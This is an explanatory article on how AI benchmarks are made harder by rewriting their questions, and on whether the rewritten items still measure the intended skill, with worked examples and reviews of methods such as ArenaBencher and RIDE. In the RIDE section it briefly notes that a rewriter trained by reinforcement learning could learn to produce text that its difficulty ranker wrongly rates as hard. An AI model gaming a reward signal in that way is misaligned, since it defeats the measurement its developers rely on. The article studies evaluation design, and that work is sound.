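# Making AI benchmarks harder by rewriting their questions, and whether they still measure the same skill

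## Why benchmarks are made harder and what a falling score can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item comes with an answer key, which records the correct answer, or a checker, a program that decides whether the model's work, such as computer code, does what the task requires. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. A model that answers 450 of 500 items correctly has an accuracy of 90%.

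People care about the 90% on those 500 items mainly as evidence of a broader capability, such as doing arithmetic or repairing software. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, point out that this step is an inference. Treating a score as evidence of a capability assumes a theory of what the capability is and how it shows up in a test. That assumption is easy to overlook until the makers rewrite the items, the score drops, and someone has to explain what the drop means.

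### How benchmarks wear out

Makers rewrite benchmarks mainly because of saturation, the state in which models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that models of very different ability can all score 0% or all score 100%, so a benchmark can compare them only when their scores fall in between. As models improve, the easy items are the first to stop separating them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of items that still tell models apart keeps shrinking as a benchmark ages.

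Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that models saturate tests expected to stay hard for years within months of their release. On a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, the host said most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, gave GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, as an example of one that lasted. It appeared at the end of 2023, and in his view models saturated it only in the winter of 2025. His colleague Tom Adamczewski was still preparing a benchmark of long programming tasks for release, and models had already saturated many of its early tasks.

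*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of saturated benchmarks, based on the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce) to get R. The saturation index, S = exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, meaning an S of 0.7 or more. The share is 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five. The share among the young benchmarks is more striking than the rise with age, which is not statistically significant.

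The count of 29, or "nearly half", is best read as a rough figure because it depends heavily on one choice in the formula. A standard error depends on the number of items, and Akhtar and colleagues replace that number with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. For a benchmark of 500 items on which the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%, the square root gives an S of 0.89, which counts as high saturation. Using all 500 items gives 0.07, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full item count on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The index is also high when progress has stalled with the top models tied at a low score, even though no model has mastered the task.

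If a saturated benchmark measures the intended skill properly, near-perfect scores mean that models can do the task, and its makers could retire it. They could also write more items of the same kind, since the larger test sets in the sample were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, although only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

When models get nearly identical scores, a benchmark is little help in choosing between them, so there is strong pressure to make the questions harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) considers a benchmark useless from the start if the top model already scores 80%, and recommends a starting accuracy of 0.1% to 10% for the most capable current models. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, the creator of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models three times better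 would still score zero. Such score targets don't specify what should make the questions hard.

### What the score is supposed to measure

In educational testing, a construct is the skill or trait that a test is meant to measure, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores, not to the test itself, so a test can support one interpretation but not another. For example, a mathematics score may be good evidence of someone's mathematical ability but poor evidence of whether they will make a good engineer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences, warns that a high score on an AI benchmark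 with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. A low score on such a benchmark may be irrelevant or misleading too.

Messick named two major threats to construct validity and held that both are present in every test. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct, as an arithmetic test without division would. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct.

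Construct-irrelevant difficulty, which comes from something other than the intended skill, is the form of this second threat that matters most when benchmark makers set out to lower scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers fail questions about things they know, so their scores are too low as a measure of their knowledge.

Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when a clue in the wording or a familiar passage lets test-takers get the answer without the skill being tested. Removing such a clue lowers scores and improves the test, so a falling score is not suspicious in itself.

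Messick granted that people can disagree about which difficulty is irrelevant to a test. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in the standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. Telling relevant difficulty from irrelevant difficulty therefore requires defining the construct first.

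### Two meanings of "difficult"

People may call an item difficult because models fail it or because solving it takes more of the intended skill. Much of the confusion about harder benchmarks comes from mixing up these two meanings. A table of scores shows whether models fail an item, but the claim that they fail because it takes more of the intended skill needs an argument. Messick (1994), in *Standards-Based Score Interpretation*, made this distinction for school examinations. He wrote that the validity of a higher performance standard depends on how far it reflects greater complexity in the construct (the skill being tested), as opposed to construct-irrelevant difficulty (difficulty from other sources).

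A question can be harder because models score lower on it or because it takes more skill, and one doesn't imply the other. Models will score very low on a question with a wrong answer key, even though it takes no extra skill. A ten-step sum takes more arithmetic than a two-step sum, but a strong model may get both right every time.

A score can fall after a revision for four reasons. The new items may require more of the intended skill, or they may require some other skill. Some of them may be faulty, with a wrong answer key, no single right answer, missing information or a broken checker. The makers may also have kept a different selection of items.

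### One word problem, rewritten three ways

Here is an invented example of an arithmetic benchmark question: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 4 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The solver multiplies 6 by 12 to get 72, then subtracts 4 to get 68.

Suppose a model gets each step of this sort right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. On a large set of two-step problems, it will score 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The benchmark's makers want a lower score, so they try three rewrites of the problems.

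The "bags" version adds a step. The baker packs the remaining rolls in bags of 4, and the question becomes how many bags she fills. The answer is 17. The model can now make a mistake at any of three steps, which lowers its accuracy to about 94%.

The "them" version changes only one phrase, so that the baker "sells 4 of them". This leaves 68 rolls if "them" means rolls, or two trays with 24 rolls if it means trays, but the answer key lists only 68. If the model interprets "them" as trays three times in ten, its accuracy drops to about 67%.

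The "backwards" version keeps the original story and adds an instruction to give the answer in words, spelled backwards. The correct reply is "thgie-ytxis". If the model reverses the spelling correctly eight times in ten, it scores about 77%.

| Version | Answer in the key | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 2 | 96% |
| Bags | 17 | 3 | 94% |
| "Them" | 68 | 2 | 67% |
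| Backwards | thgie-ytxis | 2 | 77% |

All three rewrites lower the score. The bags version lowers it least, and it is the only one that clearly requires more arithmetic. The percentages are made up but plausible, and a benchmark maker who kept whichever version models failed most often would keep the one with the broken question.

Changing the marking helps to tell the cases apart. If the makers accept 24 as well as 68, the "them" version goes back to 96%. If they have the model write down the plain number before reversing it, and mark only that, so does the backwards version. No fair change of marking does this for the bags version, because the extra failures there are wrong sums. (Even the bags version is not perfectly clean. It has an extra sentence to read, and a model could stumble on the sentence and not on the division.)

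The backwards version tests instruction-following as well as arithmetic, so we can't conclude anything definite about arithmetic from a drop from 96% to 77%. This is true even if a useful model should follow odd formatting instructions, as someone defending the version might argue.

Rewording a benchmark's questions can change a model's score even when nobody means to change the difficulty. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, comparing each model's accuracy on the original wording with its average accuracy over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different result, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the 15-point figure is a poor guide to how a leading model would do today. Even so,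 a drop of a few points means little until the benchmark's makers have also tried a neutral rewrite, which changes wording, names or numbers but should leave the difficulty the same.

### Selection and faulty items

Removing easy questions from a benchmark can lower a model's score even if the remaining questions are unchanged. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, released a new version of its composite index. One part of the index uses CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, without the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The best model scored 72% on the remaining 40. A model with that score that also solved the 30 dropped questions would get 84% on the full set, so the 12-point difference would come entirely from dropping them.

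Among models that solve all 30 of the dropped questions, the cut also multiplies every gap in score by 70/40, or 1.75. The larger gaps make a chart easier to read but add no evidence about which model is better, since the models still differ on the same questions as before and the noise grows by the same factor.

Selecting questions can also change what a benchmark covers. The same index includes HLE-Diamond, a refined version of an older expert-level exam, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half, 58% on the knowledge half and 68% overall. Keeping only the knowledge questions would have lowered its score by ten points, and a reader who did not know about the cut might have concluded that the reasoning had got harder. In Messick's terms, the shorter test would underrepresent the construct.

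If 10 items in 100 have a wrong answer key, a solver that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. Making a benchmark harder by removing the items a strong model solves can also concentrate the faulty ones. If the model solves all 90 sound items, the remaining "hard" set contains only the 10 faulty ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that benchmarks written by experts can have errors too. Mathematicians had written and vetted the problems in that benchmark, but an update in June 2026 had to address errors in 42% of them.

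Benchmark makers often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each change affected the scores. For example, Artificial Analysis revised its test of factual knowledge and hallucination (giving false answers with confidence). It removed saturated questions and questions it had already made public, added new ones, and repaired those that were ambiguous or wrong. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the revised test's own index, with a median change of 0.6. Removing easy questions lowers scores and repairing faulty ones tends to raise them, so a small net change could result from two large effects that nearly cancel.

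## Deciding what should become harder and what must stay the same

Before rewriting any questions, a benchmark's makers should write down the skill they want to measure, which features of a question should make it harder, and which should make no difference. For the baker problem, the skill might be choosing and carrying out the arithmetic needed to solve a short everyday story. An extra step should make the problem harder, but moving the story from a bakery to a flower shop should not. If the makers write this down only after seeing the scores, they can call almost any drop in accuracy a success.

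School examiners face the same problem. Fisher-Hoch and Hughes (1996), in *What Makes Mathematics Exam Questions Difficult?*, sampled 600 scripts from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16, and studied the errors on the hardest questions. They call difficulty valid when it comes from the mathematics and the examiner intended it, and invalid when it is what Messick would call construct-irrelevant, meaning unrelated to the skill being tested. Their list of sources of difficulty includes the number of steps and the need for abstract thought, but also unclear diagrams, page layout and irrelevant information. These were still hypotheses, which they planned to test by rewriting questions and trying the versions on pupils. The versions were hard to write because changing one feature often changed others.

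### Radicals and incidentals

Test designers who generate questions by computer use the term "radicals" for deep features that change a question's difficulty and "incidentals" for surface features that don't. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example for 11- and 12-year-olds. Ann pays $1,525 for a square lawn that costs $45 per square metre, and the pupil has to find the length of a side. Dividing gives an area of 33.9 square metres, and the square root is 5.8 metres. Changing the payment or price leaves the method the same, so those numbers are incidentals. The shape is a radical because finding the radius of a circular lawn takes an extra step, dividing by π before taking the root, which gives 3.3 metres.

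In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson explains why a radical affects difficulty. In her "cognitive design system", an item's features determine which mental processes the solver needs and how hard those processes are, which determines how hard the item is. Her main example is the matrix puzzle from intelligence tests, a grid of shapes with one missing. Adding rules to the grid puts more load on working memory, while making the rules more abstract demands a capacity for abstraction. A designer who leaves out the abstract rules gets a test of working memory alone. Two designers could therefore start from the same puzzles, make them equally hard, and end up measuring different abilities.

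Embretson also deals with features that tend to occur together. In existing matrix puzzles, the number of rules is correlated with how the shapes are displayed, such as whether they overlap, so it is difficult to tell which makes a puzzle hard. She separates the two by building new puzzles with every combination of them. The maker of an arithmetic benchmark could do the same with the number of steps and the size of the numbers.

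Calling a feature a radical (one that changes an item's difficulty) or an incidental (one that doesn't) is a prediction, and it can be wrong. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on 612 mathematics items generated from 48 templates, using data from 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg's schools. The designers expected a problem's setting to be incidental, but in the items on numbers and operations it changed the difficulty for 6 of 7 templates in Grade 1, 7 of 8 in Grade 3 and only 2 of 8 in Grade 5. Some radicals also had less effect on older pupils. Carrying a digit in addition made items harder in Grade 3 but had no significant effect in Grade 5, probably because the older pupils had practised it so much.

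The same edit can therefore be a radical for weak test-takers but not for strong ones. For example, larger numbers may make a question harder for a small language model but not for a leading one. Jo and Wilson's wording changes moved scores when they should not have. Benchmark makers can check each prediction by changing one feature at a time and testing several models of different strength.

Radicals and incidentals leave out a group that matters for benchmarks, edits that add difficulty unrelated to the intended skill. Rewriting the baker problem in dense legal prose would make it harder, so the edit isn't incidental, but the added difficulty is invalid in Fisher-Hoch and Hughes's sense. The table below uses "radical" only for features that raise difficulty through the intended skill and lists edits like the legal prose separately.

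| Edit to the baker problem | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a step that uses the previous result | Radical | There is one more operation to choose and carry out |
| Change 6 × 12 to 67 × 48 | Radical | The multiplication is longer and involves carrying |
| Give the number of rolls left and ask for the number of trays | Radical | The solver must work backwards |
| Turn the baker into a florist and the rolls into tulips | Incidental | The operations and numbers stay the same |
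| Tell the story in dense legal prose | Avoid | The extra work is reading |
| Require the answer in a nested data format | Avoid | The extra work is formatting |
| Mention the price of flour | Depends on the stated skill | The solver must ignore an irrelevant number |

The makers need to describe the skill precisely because their description determines whether ignoring an irrelevant detail, such as the price of flour, is part of it. Ignoring the price is part of "choosing the arithmetic that a story calls for", but if the skill is "multiplying and subtracting whole numbers", the price is a distraction.

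### Tricks, ambiguity and awkward formats

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) argues that many tasks that AI models fail are not hard in any useful sense. His examples come from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) work at a computer's command line. Its contributors spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of tasks.

He says a common way to write a bad task is to start with instructions that work and delete words until the model fails. The work is no harder, but the agent now has to guess what the author wanted. Adding misleading hints to a puzzle only makes it tricky. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number, it has failed at format compliance, which is not what a frontier benchmark is meant to test. He also objects to halving the time limit and to joining many easy tasks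 together so that something is likely to go wrong.

Bercovich suggests two checks that a benchmark maker can run. The first is to add the disputed piece of information to the instructions. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew a single fact. The second, which he calls "crux alignment", is to compare what the task's author said would be hard with where failed attempts actually broke down. If a database task was meant to be hard because lost records must be recovered, but every agent fails on the date format, then either the task or the author's claim about it has to change. Bercovich argues from reviewing experience and doesn't count how often these faults occur, but the checks are easy enough for others to try.

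Benchmark makers can reasonably include vague requests, misleading clues and fussy file formats, because real work is full of them and a useful assistant has to cope with them. Bercovich likewise accepts that joining several tasks together is legitimate when the test is meant to measure how well a model coordinates them. But the makers have to declare the extra skill, reward it properly and score it separately. The "them" version of the baker problem meets none of these conditions. A model that points out the ambiguity and asks which meaning the user intended gets no credit, while one that guesses "rolls" without mentioning the ambiguity gets full marks.

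*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) treats following awkward instructions as a separate skill. The exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, consists of tasks that most people find easy. A pilot set of 500 prompts included tests of obeying constraints and handling questions with false premises. The researchers found that broad categories often mixed several skills in one prompt, so they divided the material into 23 narrower abilities and aimed each new starting prompt at one of them. One category, with 52 prompts, tests whether a model follows strict formatting or negative instructions. Its separate score lets readers distinguish formatting failures from failures in other skills.

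A declared skill can still matter little in practice. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) discusses "gotcha" questions, which models get wrong mostly because they don't think carefully. The author suspects that models would be better at catching such mistakes in larger, real-world tasks. A benchmark maker could test this guess by putting the same traps inside longer tasks.

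### Where on the difficulty scale to add items

Makers also have to decide how hard the new items should be. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Each item's difficulty is estimated with item response theory, a family of statistical methods that infer item difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of answers. A model's benchmark score is the average of s(z) over all the items, where s(z) is the model's expected score on items of difficulty z.

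Changing the mix of difficulties can change which model ranks first, as well as each model's score. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 items at three levels of difficulty, and its makers replace 40 of the easy items with hard ones.

| Difficulty z | Model A | Model B | Items in old version | Items in new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 85% | 80 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 65% | 20 | 20 |
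| 0.9 | 28% | 45% | 0 | 40 |

On the old version, Model A scores 85.6% and Model B 81.0%. On the new one, A scores 60.0% and B 65.0%. The ranking reverses even though neither model has changed and the items may all test the same skill. Which ranking is more useful depends on how hard people's tasks are.

Sun and colleagues call that intended mix of difficulties the target distribution, μ. They measure the mismatch between a benchmark and its target with the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the smallest average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the scale to match the target. If the new version above is the target, 40% of the old items have to move up by 0.8 and the rest don't move, so W = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

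Their main theorem limits how far a mismatch can distort the comparison between two models. Let D_B be the difference between the models' scores on the benchmark, and D_μ the difference they would have under the target distribution. Then

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L × W

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes as difficulty increases. In words, the distortion is at most the mismatch multiplied by that rate. In the example, B goes from 7 points behind to 17 points ahead over a distance of 0.8, which makes L = 0.24/0.8 = 0.30. The bound is 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.096, or 9.6 points. The actual distortion is also 9.6 points, since B's lead goes from −4.6 to +5.0. (The two are equal here because the gap changes at a steady rate.)

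The models therefore keep their order if their difference under the target is larger than L × W. B's 5-point lead is smaller than 9.6, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal. The bound is more useful as a warning than as a calculation, because benchmark makers rarely know L, and anyone who has measured both models at every level of difficulty can reweight the scores instead. For a benchmark of 500 items with one attempt at each, the version of the theorem that allows for chance adds about 12 points to the bound at 95% confidence.

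Sun and colleagues' other measure is the largest gap, the longest stretch of the difficulty scale with no items in it. If a model improves only on tasks within that stretch, its score may not change, however many times evaluators repeat the test. If the model improves across a stretch wider than the largest gap, that stretch must contain at least one item, and evaluators will detect the improvement if they repeat the test enough times.

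Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was in both groups. ScienceQA had the largest mismatch, 0.178, despite its 4,241 items, so even a large benchmark can have an uneven spread of difficulty. The widest gap, 0.217, was in a mathematics competition set with only 40 problems. They also built BenchFill, an algorithm that fills such gaps by having a language model rewrite items.

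An even spread is their default only when there is no reason to prefer another target. Benchmark makers who want to compare the strongest models may want most of their items near the top of the scale.

The findings also depend on how the scale is built. Sun and colleagues set each benchmark's easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1, so a benchmark that every leading model has mastered can still have a perfectly even spread of difficulty. Adding one very hard item can also make a benchmark look worse. Suppose several hundred items are evenly spread from −2 to 2 on the original difficulty scale, and the makers add one at 4. After rescaling, the old items fill only the range from 0 to 0.67. The largest gap rises to 0.33 and the mismatch rises from almost nothing to about 0.17, though no item was removed. Makers need to put the old and new versions on the same scale to compare them.

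New, harder items are best spread over a range of difficulties, starting from that of the hardest existing ones. Ofir Press's advice to write questions that even a model three times better would fail keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but if all the new questions are that hard, the benchmark could fail to measure years of progress between the old questions and the new ones. The difficulty scale is also based only on which models fail an item, so an item with a wrong answer key will be ranked among the hardest.

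### Adding headroom without rewriting the questions

Benchmark makers can also lower scores by requiring more consistent success on easy questions. Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts each. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on it. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When failed attempts didn't count against them, they solved 100% of the families. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the strict family score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the lenient one.

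Much of the extra headroom comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Each question takes exactly as much skill as before, but the standard has changed from being able to do a task to doing it every time, which is what matters for work that nobody checks. The stricter standard also makes faulty items more damaging, because one wrong answer key is enough to fail a whole family.

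Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers considered failing it absurd. The exam's scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so differences between the best models may largely reflect how well they read images.

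Another method keeps the questions unchanged but damages the text they refer to. In *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, Bradley (2025) gives each character of a passage a probability p of being replaced with a random one, then asks a multiple-choice question about the passage. Repeating this for different values of p produces a score curve, s(p). Models that were hard to tell apart on clean text had largely separated by p = 0.3, and Bradley found values between 0.3 and 0.4 the most informative. At p = 0.4, a five-letter word stays intact only about 8% of the time.

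Bradley says that garbling adds two tasks, reconstructing the text and answering from incomplete information. The new differences between models may therefore come from those tasks and not from reading comprehension. Reporting the whole curve partly solves this problem, since s(0) is still the score on clean text and readers can see the effect of the noise separately. But at some level of damage, no one can recover the answer. Without a human baseline or another estimate of the best possible score, it is hard to know whether a low score leaves any room for improvement.

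Bradley also cut the test from 10,000 questions to the 1,027 that two models both got wrong without the passage. At p = 0.6 and above, those two models and a close relative of one of them did noticeably worse than the others, although they had been among the better models on less damaged text. Bradley attributes this to how he selected the questions.

Epoch AI recommends a larger change to the classic reasoning benchmark, which uses only text, takes experts a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and has questions that experts answer better than AI. It advises giving up at least one of these properties. In one informal test, staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40% in spring 2026, while people seemed to manage it in well under half an hour. Benchmarks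 could also use longer tasks, unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, or optimisation problems where a model can keep improving on the best human result.

Tasks like these offer plenty of headroom because they test a different skill. A model that scores 95% on written science questions and 40% on the furniture manual has not got worse at science, so the makers would do better to present the manual test as a new benchmark than as a harder version of the old one. The headroom may not last long. On one test of tracking information across very long texts, earlier models had scored below 40% before Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80%.

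## Rewriting questions in rounds with a language model

After deciding what should become harder, a benchmark's makers often have a language model write the new questions, because experts are slow and expensive. They usually work in rounds. The model proposes new versions of a question, other models try to answer them, and the makers use the results to guide the next attempt.

### The loop and the choices in it

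1. Choose an item to rewrite. Rewriting every item keeps the mix of topics roughly as it was. Rewriting a few items to reach a difficulty that the benchmark lacks is cheaper and leaves the old items in place for comparison.
2. Generate several variants. The makers can let the language model change whatever it likes, or restrict it to the radicals they have chosen, such as the number of steps. Free rewriting turns up changes that nobody had thought of, but some of them will fall outside the intended skill.
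3. Check that each variant has a correct answer and still tests the skill. For some kinds of question a program can compute the answer. For the rest, a language model is cheap enough to check every variant, while people usually check a sample or only the final versions.
4. Test a pool of models on the variants. Using a single model is cheap, but the questions may end up tailored to that model's weaknesses. A pool with a wide range of ability also lets the makers place each variant on the same difficulty scale as the old items. Some makers skip this step and predict the difficulty from the text.
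5. Keep the variants that best meet the objective, which can be the lowest score or a stated difficulty.
6. Give the kept variants to the language model as examples for the next round. This speeds up the search but can also spread mistakes. If a variant was hard because it left out a number, the next ones may leave out numbers too. Examples from both sides of the target, labelled with their difficulty, tell the model more than hard examples alone.
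7. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or once a variant is close enough to the target. Makers who want the lowest score have no natural stopping point, because a lower score always counts as better.

The objective in step 5 has the most influence on the resulting questions. Aiming for the lowest score requires no difficulty scale and quickly finds the models' weak spots, but it favours faulty questions, such as the ambiguous "them" version of the baker problem. A benchmark maker who wants questions that the model gets right about 94% of the time would keep the bags version instead.

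Aiming for a stated difficulty also lets makers spread new questions along the scale, but it takes more model runs, and the questions still need checking. A maker aiming for 67%, the model's score on the "them" version, would still pick the faulty question. The two objectives differ less when the target score is lower.

### Keeping the variants that several models fail

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites questions to make a pool of six open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, score as low as possible. One of its three source benchmarks is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like the baker's. For each item, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the skill it tests, writes five variants with answers, and checks them. Three of the six models, in rotation, then try the variants that pass. The three variants with the highest average loss, a measure of how badly the models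 did, become examples for the next round. The variant with the highest loss in the third and final round enters the new benchmark.

Liu and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to keep each variant about as difficult as the original question. Most of the added difficulty therefore presumably comes from choosing the variants that models fail and having GPT-4o learn from them.

They define the difficulty of a benchmark as

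Difficulty = 1 − (highest accuracy of any model in the pool)

On GSM8K, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, so difficulty rose from 9.9% to 41.4%. The formula measures only how much room the best model has left to improve, so adding a stronger model to the pool would lower the measured difficulty of the same questions.

Liu and colleagues also tried feedback from one model at a time instead of three. All three benchmarks were harder when the feedback came from three models. However, the share of items that a language-model judge rated faithful to the original skill was lower, falling from 94.1% to 91.3% on GSM8K and by about two percentage points on the other two benchmarks.

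The abstract says that the method makes it easier to tell models apart, but separability, the paper's own measure of this, fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K, from 17.1 to 14.5 on a set of harmful requests, and from 8.5 to 7.2 on commonsense questions. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of the pool. Choosing questions that several models fail tends to bring the models' scores closer together. Another of the paper's goals is fairness, meaning that failures should be spread evenly over the models. The fairness formula is exactly 100% minus separability, so no benchmark can improve on both.

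The models' ranking also changed. Llama 3.2 3B was 22 points ahead of Mistral 7B on the original GSM8K (74.1% to 52.2%) but 13 points behind on the new version (26.4% to 39.4%). Llama may have memorised some of the original questions, or the new questions may draw on a different skill. Scores on a neutral rewrite would help separate these explanations, because memorised answers should not help there either.

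### Training a rewriter on predicted difficulty

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, predict how hard a variant is instead of testing models on it. To collect data for the prediction, they had 35 language models answer 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as if they were students sitting an exam. They then estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory:

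P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%.

Thirty-five students are a small sample for such an estimate, so Li and colleagues added 400 simulated ones. They generated half with a neural network trained on the real students' answers and half with random draws that matched each question's success rate. With the extra students, the model's predictions of withheld answers improved from 89.8 to 91.3, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. However, the simulated students add no new information about the questions, because they are derived entirely from the original 35.

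Predicting a question's difficulty value directly from its text worked badly, with typical errors of more than one unit. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the ranker, to decide which of two questions on the same topic is harder. The ranker scores about 72 on the same 50-to-100 scale, so it does better than guessing but still makes many mistakes.

The rewriter itself is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate 2,000 rewrites by GPT-5-mini. Then it went through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward for a rewritten question is

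R = α × R_diff + β × R_cor + γ × R_key

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. R_diff is the ranker's probability that the new question is harder, minus its probability that the old one is. If those are 80% and 20%, R_diff is 0.6. R_cor is +1 if GPT-5-mini judges the rewrite correct and −1 if not. R_key is a smaller reward for the right format and a reasonable length.

No model has to attempt the new questions during this training, so scoring thousands of them takes little compute. However, the rewriter could learn to produce text that the ranker wrongly rates as difficult mathematics.

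Li and colleagues used the finished rewriter on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME and 40 from the 2023 AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Across 26 models, scores fell by an average of 21.73%. This drop is relative, so a model that goes from three correct answers to one counts as falling by 67%. The average drop is about 8 percentage points.

Much of the drop came from the weaker models. Llama 4 Scout went from nine correct answers on the original AIME to one on the new version. The six models that had scored at least 90% on the original AIME lost an average of 5 percentage points, or one and a half questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score didn't drop on either competition. The new versions were still close to saturated for the strongest models.

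### Whether a falling score confirms that the test is valid

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that the drop exposes limited robustness in mathematical reasoning and confirms the validity of their evaluation. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. A robust solver keeps its score when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter, but RIDE's questions are supposed to be harder, so even a perfectly robust solver of limited ability would score lower on them.

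The conclusion about validity holds only if the new answer keys are right, the added difficulty is mathematical, and the drop in scores is larger than chance would produce. The drop also can't come mainly from models having memorised the published originals.

There is good evidence that the answer keys are correct. GPT-5 removed questions that were unsolvable or had wrong answers, and people with at least a bachelor's degree then corrected the remaining errors by hand. The best evidence for the quality of the questions is that some models scored very high, since models rarely match a wrong answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 in its thinking mode all scored 100% on the rewritten AMC, and Grok 4 got 29 of the 30 rewritten AIME questions right.

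The evidence that the added difficulty is mathematical is weaker. In the rewriting prompt, Li and colleagues suggest more calculation and more advanced concepts, but also distracting or unnecessary information. To check quality, they had GPT-5 compare RIDE's versions with rewrites made by fixed rules, such as replacing the numbers, using criteria that included keeping the core skill. GPT-5 preferred RIDE's version in 59% of its judgments on the AMC and 63% on the AIME, but preferring one rewrite to another doesn't show that either preserves the skill. They also told GPT-5 not to solve the problems, and disclosed that one rewrite came from a model and the other from rules.

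A published example from a training set that Li and colleagues made with the same rewriter shows how the skill can shift. In the original question, a bag holds 100 different marbles and someone picks 10 at a time. The solver has to find how many picks give a 95% chance of having seen every marble. The new version raises the chance to 99% and tells the solver which approximation to use. What remains is to find the smallest whole number n for which

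100 × e^(−n/10) ≤ 0.01

The answer is 93. A solver who ignores the instruction and calculates exactly gets 88, which doesn't match the key. Li and colleagues count the larger number of picks as added difficulty, but it doesn't give the solver any extra work. The question also prescribes the method, so the solver doesn't have to find one. If models fail this version more often, it may be because they didn't follow the instruction.

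AIME scores are noisy because the test has only 30 questions. Each is worth 3.3 points, and a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 points. Averaging over 26 models reduces the noise only partly, because they all answered the same questions. When Li and colleagues gave two models up to eight attempts per question, the gap between old and new versions remained, so bad luck on a single attempt is an unlikely explanation. Flawed questions could still explain the gap, because a model can fail a flawed question eight times in a row.

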